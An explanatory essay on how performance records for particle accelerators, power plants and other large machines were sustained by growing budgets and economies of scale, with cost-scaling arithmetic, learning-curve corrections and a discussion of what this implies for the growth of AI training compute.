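# Performance curves sustained by ever-larger projects: how they ended for accelerators, telescopes, turbines, tankers, airliners and wind turbines, and what that implies for AI training runs

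## How spending on bigger projects can keep a performance curve rising

Historians of technology often plot records against time, such as the energy of the most powerful particle accelerator, the width of the largest telescope mirror, or the output of the largest steam turbine. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten, the points can lie close to a straight line for decades. The rise is partly due to better engineering, which is how most readers interpret it, but a machine can also break a record simply because somebody paid for a bigger one. A chart of performance alone does not show how much each contributed.

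This separation matters when extending the curve because budget-driven growth, the improvement that comes from spending more on each record project, can't continue forever. It lasts only while budgets grow faster than the economy or the customers who pay, and no payer can allow that indefinitely. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied this reasoning to research as a whole. Science had grown by an estimated five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) in three centuries, according to the foreword of *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, a later edition of his book. In a 1963 passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*, Price calculated that growth by another two orders of magnitude would mean two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog in the world.

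Particle accelerators, optical telescopes, steam turbines, supertankers, airliners and wind turbines improved for a time largely because each record machine was bigger than the last. The computing behind AI now seems to be growing in a similar way.

### Splitting growth into money and value

The arithmetic starts from an identity:

performance = spending × price-performance

Performance equals spending multiplied by price-performance, where spending is the cost of the record project and price-performance is the amount of performance that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. This equation is true by definition, so it doesn't explain why performance rises, but it separates the contribution of spending from that of price-performance.

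Suppose, to invent an example, that the best machine of some kind becomes ten times as powerful in ten years. Over the same decade the budget for the record machine rises fivefold, from $100 million to $500 million, while a dollar comes to buy twice as much performance. The growth factors multiply: 5 × 2 = 10. To say how much of the rise came from money, one needs shares that add up to the whole, and the factors themselves do not (5 and 2 make 7). Their logarithms do:

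log 10 = log 5 + log 2, or 1 = 0.70 + 0.30

So larger budgets accounted for about 70% of the growth, and better value for money accounted for the rest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, uses the same method on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It divides the growth among the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the computation. Epoch's median growth rates for these three multiply to a factor of about 3.6 a year, but when it measures total growth directly, it gets about 4.2. The results differ because some models lack data for at least one of the three.

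If the hypothetical machine's budget is frozen at $500 million, its performance doubles over the next decade instead of rising tenfold. Performance rises about 2.7-fold if the budget keeps pace with an economy growing 3% a year. In both cases progress slows but doesn't stop, and someone looking only at the first few years of the slowdown could easily attribute it to bad luck.

We can use the same figures to estimate how long a payer might delay the bend in the curve. If spending on a project rises fivefold per decade while national income grows 3% a year, the project's share of national income rises by a factor of about 3.7 per decade. A project that starts at 0.01% of national income would reach 1% after about 35 years and 100% after about 70.

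The 70% may understate the role of spending. Larger machines are often cheaper per unit of capacity (economies of unit scale), so some of the gain in price-performance may exist only because the budget rose. If so, freezing the budget would also remove part of the other 30%. Improving price-performance also costs money. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) uses an identity of the same form, in which long-run growth is the number of researchers times the productivity of each. It reports that doubling computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip buyers see steadily better value but not the increased research spending behind it.

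### Reading the growth figures

People who study these curves usually quote a doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If something grows by a factor g each year, its doubling time is log 2 divided by log g. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year. In the invented example, performance doubles every 3.0 years, spending every 4.3 years and price-performance every 10 years. The contributions can be added when they are expressed as doublings per decade rather than as doubling times, so 2.3 from spending and 1 from price-performance give 3.3 for performance.

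A doubling time is an average, so it can hide long periods without improvement. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined about 1.74 million electronic components from distributors' catalogues. They counted an advance whenever the best available value of a property, such as memory speed, improved by more than about 26% between one observation year and the next. Nearly 78% of the episodes of advance lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first jump accounted for 79% of the total gain on average. If mass-produced parts improve in jumps, giant machines that appear once every several years should improve even less smoothly, so the absence of two or three expected records is weak evidence that a trend has ended.

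Costs have to be adjusted for inflation, which can otherwise look like growth in spending or make a fall in price look smaller. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the price of solar panels as $256 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a drop by a factor of about 310. But $256 in 1956 was worth about $1,910 in 2013 money, so the real price fell by a factor of about 2,330. The solar curve also differs from curves driven by growing budgets, because it tracks the price per watt, which could fall without anyone building a record-breaking panel.

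A record describes only the frontier machine, the largest or most powerful working machine of its kind at a given date. The typical machine may be far behind it. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's catalogues, the median share of products that came within a quarter of the frontier value was 1.46%. The share is small partly because they set the frontier at the best 1% of a year's products, but strikingly few others come close. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2019), Garfinkel observed that compute figures for the largest AI experiments describe only the best-funded teams. If progress depends more on what an ordinary talented researcher can afford, we can learn relatively little about the future from those figures.

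The size of a machine is different from the size of the industry that uses it. *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies* (Wilson, 2012) separates four levels. In wind power, the unit is one turbine, the plant is a wind farm, the industry is all the turbines together, and the system is the whole electricity supply. An industry can grow many times over while unit size stays the same, because firms build more units, so a halt in the record size doesn't prove that the technology has stalled.

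Wilson (2009) conceded in *Meta-analysis of unit and industry level scaling dynamics in energy technologies* that the choice of what counts as one unit is partly subjective. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably the training run, the computation on many chips over weeks or months that produces a model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A run can't use more chips than exist, so the first rate cannot exceed the second indefinitely.

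### Three ways the growth can end

The most obvious ending comes when no government or firm will pay for the next machine, even though it would work and might be better value than the last. This can happen long before the project takes up a large part of anyone's income, because other uses compete for the same money. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 description of the growth of AI computing, said that cost would eventually limit how many chips a run could use and that physics would limit how efficient each chip could become.

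Growth can also end because larger units stop being cheaper for the capacity they provide. Engineers often model cost as proportional to capacity raised to an exponent, and larger units cost less per unit of capacity only while that exponent is below one. Breakdowns, long construction times and complexity can push it above one. A buyer with plenty of money then does better to order two machines of the old size than one twice as large.

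Building several machines instead of a bigger one works only if their performance adds up. Two power stations deliver twice the electricity of one, but adding a second accelerator does not double the energy a particle can reach. Where performance does not add up, setting a higher record with the same technology requires a bigger machine, even if it is poor value for money, and the funder must decide whether to pay for it.

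The remaining possibility is that too few customers want units that large. A machine may run well and cost less per unit of capacity than smaller ones, yet sell poorly because most customers cannot use all its capacity. Wilson's comparison of energy technologies offers a way to spot this. The average new unit grows along with the largest when customers have similar needs, but lags behind as the largest grows when their needs vary, because only some of them can use the extra size. Wilson found that growth in unit size is most characteristic of technologies with both clear economies of scale and a uniform market.

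In practice the three limits can be hard to tell apart. A manufacturer that cancels a larger model for lack of orders has met a market limit, but its accounts will show a project it could not afford. The trend in cost per unit of capacity across the last machines built before the halt helps distinguish them. If that cost was still falling, the limit was the payer or the market. If it had levelled off or begun to rise, larger machines were no longer more economical.

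The curve can continue after any of these endings if a different kind of machine reaches the same performance more cheaply. Whether a chart shows this depends on what it measures. A plot of mirror diameter must stop rising when mirrors stop growing, but a plot of how much detail astronomers can see may keep rising.

### Why people compare AI with these histories, and a warning

AI training runs also grow largely through higher spending. Epoch AI's figures show training costs rising 3.5-fold a year, which implies that larger budgets account for roughly three quarters of the growth in compute. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) assumed that the richest payer would spend at most 1% of American GDP on one experiment, about the scale of the wartime Manhattan Project. At the rate costs were then growing, they would reach that limit in five or six years. Even hardware that cut the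 price of computing a thousandfold beyond the normal trend would delay this by only another three or four years, because spending was growing so quickly.

Garfinkel went further, arguing that in most fields people treat fast-rising inputs as bad news, because the rise means each unit of input has achieved less than they had supposed. On that reading, the growth of AI compute was a reason to expect a slowdown fairly soon. Garfinkel also set out the best reply, which is that if some fixed amount of computing is enough for very capable systems, even a curve that must end may reach that amount first. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make this reply convincing.

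So far the slowdown in capabilities has not come. Compute growth did slow, from about tenfold a year in Carey's data to about fivefold since 2020, although the two series cover different sets of models. Yet Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A forecaster can be right that a curve is unsustainable and still be badly wrong about how far it will go. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* argued more generally in October 2025 that every exponential eventually flattens. That is surely true, but it leaves open how many doublings remain, as Axios acknowledged.

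We can estimate the missing number from older technologies only with great caution, because people remember these cases partly for the way they ended. The political scientist Barbara Geddes explained this danger in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), using the theory that repressing labour unions helps poor countries grow. Scholars had studied a handful of fast growers, such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, found repression in all of them and concluded that it contributed to growth. When Geddes examined a much wider set of developing countries, including slow growers, the relationship disappeared, because many countries had repressed their unions and stayed poor.

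A list of machines that stopped growing carries the same risk. Even if every one of them had a soaring budget just before the halt, that would not show that soaring budgets bring a halt on. Testing that would also require technologies whose budgets soared and whose curves kept rising, and those are less likely to make the list. According to Geddes, such a sample can explain differences among its own members, such as why one machine ran out of money and another ran out of customers. It cannot be used to estimate the odds that a new case will end by a particular date.

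Collections of success stories have the opposite fault. Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies, chosen mainly because the data were available, then dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. That suited their purpose of testing forecasts for technologies that are getting cheaper. But one of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost had been rising. A reader who took the remaining 53 as a fair sample of all technology would be much too confident that trends continue.

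## Why larger machines are cheaper per unit, and where that stops

A buyer who needs more capacity can order several machines or one larger one. In many industries the larger machine has cost less than several small ones of the same total capacity, so record sizes kept rising even among buyers who cared only about value for money. Engineers describe the relationship with a power law:

cost = k × capacity^b

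The constant k sets the price level for a given kind of machine, and b is the cost-capacity exponent. A larger machine is cheaper per unit of capacity only if b is below 1.

Chemical engineers have long used 0.6 for b when they have no better figure. The earliest known account of this six-tenths rule is an article by Roger Williams Jr. in the magazine *Chemical Engineering* in December 1947. The rule seems to have come from comparing prices that firms had already paid rather than from theory. Doubling capacity under this rule multiplies total cost by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, so each unit of capacity costs 24% less. A tenfold increase in capacity cuts the cost per unit by 60%.

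The rule holds fairly well for single pieces of equipment. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) uses exponents of 0.59 for filters, 0.62 for ion-exchange equipment and 0.67 for centrifuges to price large fermentation plants. *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators* (2014) gives about 0.5 for tunnels and electrical transformers.

Estimates of b vary much more for whole power plants. *Separating Economies of Scale and Learning Effects in Technology Cost Improvements* (Healey, 2015) collected published estimates for a dozen energy technologies. Converted to b, the median is 0.51 for heat pumps, 0.76 for nuclear reactors, 0.85 for coal plants and 0.91 for wind turbines. The 14 nuclear estimates run from 0.25 to about 1.15, so researchers disagree on whether larger reactors are cheaper per unit of capacity. Part of the spread comes from differences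 in method. Wilson's 2009 study cites two statistical analyses of American coal units, both covering 1960 to 1980. One found that doubling a unit's size cut the cost per unit of capacity by 12%, and the other found a cut of 20 to 24%.

### Where the savings come from

The usual explanation for an exponent near 0.6 is geometric. A spherical tank of radius r has a wall of area 4πr² and holds a volume of 4πr³/3. Doubling the volume multiplies the radius by only 1.26 and the wall area by 1.59. If the tank's cost is proportional to its wall area, cost grows as volume to the power of two-thirds. Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025) derive the exponent this way in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology*. Chemical Engineering's *Why Big Always Wins* extends the idea to anything that holds material, including pipes, trucks and ships.

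*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) cites a 1974 finding by Gold that doubling a blast furnace's capacity raised its cost by 60%, close to the 59% that the geometry predicts.

But the derivation assumes that a larger tank can have a wall of the same thickness. A larger pressure vessel needs a thicker wall, because the stress in the wall rises with the radius. To keep the stress constant, the builder must thicken the wall in proportion to the radius. The amount of steel then grows as r² × r = r³, as fast as the contents, so a larger vessel needs just as much steel per unit of volume. Where measured exponents are well below 1, the savings must come from something other than geometry.

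Many of the savings from building larger come from costs that hardly change with size. A large plant needs roughly as many control instruments as a small one, and engineers design each only once. The National Academy of Construction's *Diseconomies of Scale* notes that a big project may need only one workers' camp, and that electricians may take no longer to connect a large piece of equipment than a small one. A power station with one 500 MW unit also does not need five times the staff of a station with one 100 MW unit.

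Process Engineering's *Cost/Capacity Relationships from first principles* endorses a formula from Allen and Page (1975) in which a whole plant's exponent, b, is the average of its components' exponents, weighted by what each component costs. If half of a plant's budget goes to vessels with an exponent of two-thirds, 30% to materials whose cost grows in direct proportion to capacity, and 20% to design and controls whose cost is fixed, the plant's exponent is 0.33 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.63.

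That figure is only correct near the original size. If the owner builds the same plant 100 times larger, the proportional costs rise from 30% of the budget to 73%, and the exponent rises to 0.91. The larger plant costs 41 times as much as the original, whereas an exponent of 0.63 would give 18 times. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* similarly warns that the formula probably underestimates costs badly when the size changes by a factor of 100. So even without breakdowns or delays, the savings from each further doubling tend to shrink.

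### Costs that grow with size

Capacity is useful only while the machine is running, so a larger machine can lose its cost advantage by being out of service more often. Suppose the smaller unit is available 85% of the time and the cost exponent b is 0.6. A unit twice the size costs 0.76 times as much per unit of capacity, so its advantage disappears if its availability falls to 0.76 × 85%, or about 64%. With the median exponent for coal plants, 0.85, doubling the size saves only 10%, and the advantage disappears at an availability of 77%. This calculation overstates the larger unit's advantage because it counts only the purchase price and not the cost of buying replacement output during an outage.

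Outages matter more when each one removes a larger part of the supply. If every generator is available 85% of the time, one 1,000 MW generator and ten 100 MW generators can both supply 850 MW on average. But if the small generators fail independently, together they can supply at least 700 MW about 95% of the time, while the large one can do so only 85% of the time. An electricity company that depends on the large generator must therefore keep more spare plant ready, and a cost comparison should include that reserve, which is not part of the generator's price.

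The strength of materials also limits size, as Galileo described. When a structure is enlarged in proportion, the strength of its supports grows with the square of their width, but the weight they carry grows with the cube. *Applying Scaling Laws in Process Engineering* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2019) gives the example of a giant 20 times as tall as a person. Its legs are 400 times as strong but carry 8,000 times the weight, so its strength relative to its weight is 5% of ours. Designers can compensate with a cleverer shape or, at extra cost, with thicker parts or better alloys. A machine working close to the limits of its materials is also more likely to break. Telescope mirrors and wind turbine rotors run into this problem.

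Large projects usually take longer to build, and their owners pay interest before they earn anything. If interest is 8% a year and spending is even over the construction period, interest adds about 12% to the cost of a three-year project and 38% to the cost of an eight-year one. If doubling the size of a plant stretches construction from three years to eight, the 24% saving shrinks to about 7%, and delays can easily remove the rest. Wilson's 2009 study describes an analysis by Zimmerman of the first 41 nuclear plants in the United States. Doubling the reactor size appeared to save 12%, but the effect was not statistically significant, and long construction times, delays and rising input prices outweighed it.

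Larger projects also overrun their budgets more often in some industries. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) examined cost overruns in 350 electricity projects. The risk of an overrun tended to rise with project size for hydroelectric, nuclear and fossil-fuel plants, but fell for solar and wind farms. A big solar farm consists of many identical small units, so overruns seem to depend more on the size of the unit than on the size of the project.

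Builders of large units have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. An industry that installs a gigawatt of capacity gets 1,000 repetitions if each unit is 1 MW, and eight if each is 125 MW. Pratama and colleagues use the term "knowledge gap" for what happens when unit sizes grow faster than experience allows, and they estimate the resulting cost penalty for coal plants at 39%. That estimate depends heavily on their model, which assumes that the largest safe step in size rises with the logarithm of the number of units already built.

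Transport sets a more abrupt limit. A manufacturer can finish a part in the factory only if it fits on the roads, railways or ships that lead to the site. Workers have to assemble anything slightly larger on site, often outdoors and with less suitable tools, so the cost can jump even if b was low up to that point. The product has to travel too. Stockholm Environment Institute's *The bigger the better* notes that one large power station or wastewater plant pays only if its savings exceed the cost of the network that connects it to its users.

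A large unit also commits its owner to a forecast of demand. Suppose an electricity company expects demand to grow by 100 MW a year for ten years. It can build one 1,000 MW plant now or add a 100 MW plant at the start of each year. Each small plant costs 1 unit, and the discount rate is 8% a year. The ten small plants cost 7.2 in today's money, because the company pays for most of them later. At b = 0.6 the large plant costs 4.0 and is clearly the better choice. At b = 0.85 it costs 7.1, so the company gains almost nothing by building it, even if the forecast is perfect. If demand stops growing after five years, a company that built small plants has spent only 4.3, while one that built the large plant still has to pay for all of it, though half of it is idle.

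Something like this may have happened in the late 1970s, when American utilities moved back from high-pressure "supercritical" coal units to an older design that was less efficient and gained less from size. Wilson's 2009 study reports one explanation, that weak demand after the oil shocks had made large, slow projects too risky.

### Many small units, then a burst of growth

None of these costs fixes a permanent maximum size. Pratama and colleagues note that the size at which diseconomies set in has risen over time, as manufacturers learned to build larger machines. Wilson's studies of 2009 and 2012 show how this usually went. They cover oil refineries, coal, gas, nuclear and wind power, jet aircraft, cars and compact fluorescent light bulbs, and the second adds hydroelectric power. Wilson expressed the capacity of each in megawatts, converting aircraft engine thrust to power, for example,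 and then fitted an S-shaped logistic curve:

size = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling the curve approaches, r is its steepness and t₀ is the year it reaches half of K. Wilson used the fit to calculate how many years a technology took to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

Firms typically spend decades building many units before making them much larger. Wilson counted the years and the units from the first commercial machine until new ones reached 10% of the eventual maximum size. Coal power took about 50 years and more than 775 units in the industrialised countries, gas power about 50 years and more than 400 units, and hydroelectric power about 40 years and 3,500 units.

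Then unit size rises quickly. The largest new coal unit in the industrialised countries stayed at or below 300 MW from 1930 to 1955, but reached 1,300 MW by 1973. Between 1955 and 1973, the average new unit grew from 100 MW to 400 MW. The largest nuclear units took 11 years to grow from 10% to 90% of their eventual maximum size, while jet aircraft took 19 years and gas units took 41. Maximum size then levels off, and the industry grows mainly by building more units. Countries that adopted coal, gas or nuclear power later did not increase unit sizes any faster, which suggests that much of the necessary knowledge was hard to import.

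Nuclear power is the exception, because it reached the 10% mark after only ten years and 25 units. Wilson argued in 2012 that this exception supports the rule, since rapid upscaling made reactors more complex and helped to halt the industry's growth in the late 1970s. That is plausible, but one case can't separate the effects of haste, safety regulation and nuclear technology itself. Wind power offers a better comparison. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands pushed early for large turbines and failed to build lasting industries at that stage, while Denmark built more than 1,400 small turbines first and succeeded. Even so, South Korea and China cut the cost of large reactors by repeating standard designs at a steady pace, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Right Sizing Reactors* (2026).

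Wilson's pattern is more useful for understanding the past than for forecasting. A logistic curve always has a ceiling, so anyone who fits one has assumed that growth will stop. Wilson knew this, and accepted a fit for industry growth only if the data had reached 60% of the estimated ceiling. Before the halfway point, a logistic curve looks just like exponential growth, and the estimate of the ceiling is very uncertain. The early phase is also hard to identify at the time, because an observer cannot know when a technology has reached 10% of its maximum size until the maximum is known. The 60% requirement also excluded technologies that were still growing exponentially, such as solar power.

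### How learning curves confuse size with experience

Many forecasts of technology costs rely on Wright's law, named after the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright, who observed in 1936 that production becomes cheaper with experience. In the law's usual form, cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative output doubles. Early studies counted output in units, such as airframes. Energy researchers switched to counting it in megawatts, which creates a problem whenever the units are growing.

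Suppose an industry learns nothing from experience and its costs follow the six-tenths rule exactly. It builds ten units of 100 MW, then ten each of 200, 400 and 800 MW. The cost per megawatt falls by 24% with each generation, while cumulative capacity rises from 1,000 MW to 15,000 MW. An analyst who plots cost per megawatt against cumulative capacity will find a learning rate of about 20%. If unit size then stays at 800 MW, costs will stop falling, but the analyst will predict another 20% drop by the time cumulative capacity reaches 30,000 MW.

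Healey tried to remove this error from real data. For each year, he used published exponents to calculate how much the change in average unit size should have altered costs, removed that amount, and fitted a new learning curve to the adjusted costs. The median learning rate across the technologies fell from 6.5% to 2.4% per doubling of capacity, and from 9.3% to 2.9% per doubling of the number of units. For coal power, the rate per doubling of capacity fell from 13.4% to 4.7%.

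These results depend on the scale exponents used. When Healey used the strongest published estimates of scale savings, the median learning rate dropped to about 1%. With the weakest, it rose above its uncorrected value, because some of those estimates imply that larger units cost more per unit of capacity. With the estimates he thought most reliable, the correction removed about a third of the learning rate. Ordinary regression cannot reliably separate the effects of unit size and cumulative output, because the two often rise together, with correlations above 0.9 in many of his datasets.

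Pratama and colleagues estimated the effects of learning and unit size together for nuclear, coal, gas, geothermal, wind and solar power. On average they assigned 69% of past cost changes to learning and 22% to unit size, which makes confusing the two look less serious than in Healey's base case. But the shares varied widely between technologies, and for wind they attributed 74% of the change to larger turbines.

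The error can also go the other way. Offshore wind costs appeared to rise by about 7% with each doubling of capacity on an ordinary learning curve. Pratama and colleagues found that doubling turbine size cut costs by about 48%, while doubling the number of turbines raised them by 28%, partly because developers had moved into deeper water farther from shore. Both of these estimates are suspiciously large, and two effects that nearly cancel are difficult to estimate separately. But it seems right that a simple learning curve can miss savings while units are still growing, and that it overstates future savings once they approach their maximum size.

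### The case for small units

If experience lowers costs too, a manufacturer might do just as well by making many small units. *Small Modular Infrastructure* (Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues, 2013) argues that this is now true of much of the infrastructure that engineers have traditionally built as large as possible. It claims that learning in mass production generally saves as much capital as building large. Drawing on a case study of American electricity generation, it also claims that the main operating advantage of large units is lower labour costs, and that cheap automation can eliminate this advantage. It adds that small units give owners more freedom over where to build, how to operate and when to invest. *Building Small is the Next Big Thing* (Nettler, 2012) reports that the same researchers saw early signs of the shift in nuclear reactors, chlorine plants, biomass energy and data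 centres.

We can test the first claim with simple arithmetic. For a fixed total capacity, halving the size of each unit doubles the number of units. The manufacturer trades one doubling of size for one doubling of experience, so small units are cheaper when the learning rate is greater than the saving from size. Under the six-tenths rule, the learning rate would have to exceed 24% per doubling. The table compares the saving from size with the learning rate, using Healey's median exponents and the learning rates that remain after his correction.

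| Technology | Saving from doubling unit size | Saving from doubling the number of units built |
|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 9% | 16% |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 6% | 11% |
| Coal plants | 10% | 14% |
| Heat pumps | 29% | 21% |
| Hydroelectric plants | 16% | 5% |
| Nuclear reactors (industrialised countries) | 16% | 3% |
| Gas combined-cycle plants | 14% | −2% (costs rose) |
| Liquefied natural gas plants | 22% | −4% (costs rose) |

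Building more units saves more than building larger ones for solar modules, wind turbines and, more surprisingly, coal plants, but clearly saves less for the last four technologies. The two columns are not independent, because assuming a larger saving from size leaves less of the cost decline to attribute to learning. Still, "generally matched" looks too strong for what these industries have achieved. Dahlgren and colleagues could reply that most of the last four are large plants assembled on site, and that their argument concerns factory production, where learning should be faster.

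Some evidence supports that reply. Wilson and colleagues found in 2020 that technologies with smaller units had higher learning rates even after they removed the effect of unit size, although size explained only about a third of the variation. A manufacturer of small units can also learn from every customer's order, whereas the saving from a large unit depends on one customer being able to use its full capacity.

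Wilson and colleagues favour small units but list several objections to them. Large numbers of units are harder to coordinate, and controlling them digitally brings security and privacy risks. Every purchase takes time and effort, so buying many small units can be more work than buying one large one. Mass production requires a standard design, and an industry may get stuck with a poor one. Some activities, such as long-haul flights and steel and cement making, have no small substitute. Larger units have also produced very large savings in the past. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970 to larger plants.

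Whether small modular reactors can compete with large ones depends heavily on the learning rate. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance presents them as a way to replace economies of scale with economies of volume. At Healey's median exponent for nuclear power, the first 300 MW reactor costs about 40% more per unit of capacity than a 1,200 MW one. If each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10%, the small design matches the large one's unit cost after about nine reactors. If the learning rate stays at the 3% in the table, that takes more than 2,000. The large design's cost would also fall as more were built, as it did in South Korea and China, which would raise both numbers.

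## Particle accelerators: the Livingston plot and the cost of the next collider

An accelerator uses electric fields to push charged particles, usually protons or electrons, close to the speed of light, so that they collide with other particles. Part of the collision energy turns into new particles. Heavier particles take more energy to make, so physicists looking for them have always wanted higher-energy machines. They measure this energy in electronvolts, where one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing a potential difference of one volt. A GeV is a billion electronvolts, and a TeV is a trillion.

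M. Stanley Livingston, who helped build the first circular accelerator as a student, summarised the field's progress in a 1954 book. According to Symmetry's *Livingston plot*, he noted that new machines raised the record energy tenfold every six years, a doubling time of 1.8 years. Other physicists have kept his chart of record energies up to date. Palmer and Gallardo's *High Energy Colliders* puts the growth at about 33-fold per decade over six decades, a doubling every two years, whereas telescope mirrors have taken decades to double in width.

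### A straight line made of several technologies

The line spans several kinds of machine. *From Accelerators to Storage Rings to ?* (Panofsky, 1983) describes a succession of technologies, each of which reached a practical limit before another took over.

The electrostatic machines of the 1930s pushed particles across a single large voltage. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton used one to split the atomic nucleus in 1932. Such machines can exceed a million volts, but if the voltage is raised far enough, the insulation fails and the machine sparks. Rolf Wideröe had shown a way round this in 1928, by timing an alternating voltage so that it pushed the same particles twice. In 1931 Ernest Lawrence and Livingston used a magnet to bend the particles' path into a spiral, so that they crossed the same accelerating gap many times. Their machine, the first cyclotron, was about four inches across.

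A cyclotron's voltage alternates at a fixed frequency. Near the speed of light, particles gain energy but hardly any speed, so they fall out of step with the voltage. The synchrocyclotrons of the 1940s varied the frequency to match, but they still needed a solid magnet as wide as the particles' whole spiral path. A synchrotron strengthens its magnetic field as the particles gain energy, which keeps them on one circle, so it needs only a narrow ring of magnets. In the 1950s physicists learned to focus the beam much more tightly, which made very large rings possible. In the 1960s they began colliding two beams travelling in opposite directions.

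Panofsky gave an example of how hard these changes were to foresee. Near the end of the Second World War, the physicist Luis Alvarez calculated that a cyclotron's cost rose with the cube of its energy, while a straight accelerator's cost rose only in proportion to its energy. He concluded that all future proton accelerators would be straight. The calculation was correct, but the designers of circular machines "insisted on changing the rules". Anyone who predicts the end of a curve from the costs of existing machines may make the same mistake. Still, the curve depended on a steady supply of inventions, and in 1983 Panofsky could not see where the next one would come from.

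### Equivalent energy and collision energy

For colliders, the modern version of the chart plots the energy that a single beam would need to produce an equally violent collision with a proton at rest, rather than the energy of the collider's own beams. This makes colliders comparable with older machines, but it also makes progress look much faster.

The energy available for making new particles, called the collision energy, follows from a relation in special relativity:

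(collision energy)² = (total energy)² − (total momentum × c)²

Suppose a proton with energy E hits another at rest, and write m for a proton's rest energy, 0.938 GeV. The total energy is E + m. The moving proton supplies all the momentum p, and for any proton E² − (pc)² = m². The right-hand side therefore becomes 2Em + 2m², and at high energies the second term is negligible:

(collision energy)² ≈ 2Em

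When two equal beams meet head-on, their momenta cancel, so the collision energy is simply the energy of both particles added together. To find the single beam that would do the same job, we solve for E:

equivalent energy ≈ (collision energy)² ÷ 2m

The most powerful collider today is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Each of its two beams carries 6.8 TeV per proton, so the collision energy is 13.6 TeV, or 13,600 GeV. The equivalent energy is 13,600² ÷ 1.876, or about 98.6 million GeV (98,600 TeV). Symmetry once printed the chart without explaining its units and later added a correction.

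Much of the chart's steepness comes from this conversion. A 1 TeV proton that hits a stationary target gives a collision energy of only 43 GeV. Two such protons meeting head-on give 2,000 GeV, which a single beam hitting a stationary target would need about 2,100 TeV to match. Adding the second beam therefore raises the plotted value 2,100-fold, although the accelerator gives each proton no more energy. From then on, every doubling of collision energy quadruples the plotted value, so the plotted value doubles in half the time that collision energy takes to double.

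AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) fitted a single exponential to each measure and found no jump in either larger than ten years of earlier progress. That test is for sudden jumps, so it would not detect a slowdown. Shiltsev's *Ultimate Colliders* (2023) lists every collider so far, and we can use its figures to calculate growth rates for the machines that set proton records. The ISR was CERN's first proton collider, and the Tevatron was at Fermilab, near Chicago.

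| Period | Collision energy | Doubling time, collision energy | Doubling time, equivalent energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR (1971) to Tevatron (1987) | 63 to 1,960 GeV | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Tevatron (1987) to LHC (2009) | 1,960 to 13,600 GeV | 7.9 years | 3.9 years |
| LHC (2009) to late 2026 | 13,600 GeV | no growth | no growth |

These rates are approximate, because the Tevatron and the LHC reached the energies shown some years after they opened. But the slowdown is far too large for those delays to explain. Shiltsev (2014), in *High-energy Particle Colliders*, also dates the slowdown to the early 1990s. Until then, collision energy had risen about tenfold per decade, which is a hundredfold in equivalent energy.

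Neither measure shows how much physicists learn. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale*, which Bruce King of Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote for a 1999 workshop, points out that the masses of known particles are spread fairly evenly along a logarithmic scale. If undiscovered particles follow the same pattern, each tenfold increase in energy reveals about as many as the last. Decades of exponential growth in energy would then have brought only linear progress in discovery.

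### Better technology, then bigger budgets

Panofsky wrote that the cost per unit of energy had fallen throughout the chart's history, which let physicists build higher-energy machines without a proportional rise in cost. The table below shows whether this continued. The first two costs are Panofsky's, adjusted to 2014 dollars using US consumer prices. The other two come from *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, by Vladimir Shiltsev of Fermilab, and include the cost of the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), which the US Congress cancelled in 1993.

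| Machine | Collision energy | Cost (2014 dollars) | Cost per TeV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermilab's original accelerator, with a stationary target | 0.031 TeV | $0.95 billion | $31 billion |
| Tevatron, as a hypothetical new laboratory | 2 TeV | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| LHC | 14 TeV (design) | $7–11 billion | $0.5–0.8 billion |
| SSC | 40 TeV (design) | $19–25 billion | $0.5–0.6 billion |

Colliding beams and superconducting magnets cut the cost per TeV about fiftyfold between the first two machines. Collision energy rose 65-fold for a quarter more money, so on a logarithmic scale spending accounts for about 5% of the increase. Between the Tevatron and the LHC, energy rose sevenfold and cost rose six- to ninefold, so spending accounts for roughly all of the increase. Panofsky's figures probably leave out some overheads that Shiltsev's include, but if the Tevatron's true cost was twice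 as high, spending still accounts for 55 to 80% of this second increase. All these shares would halve if we measured equivalent energy instead, because the same money would then have bought twice as many doublings.

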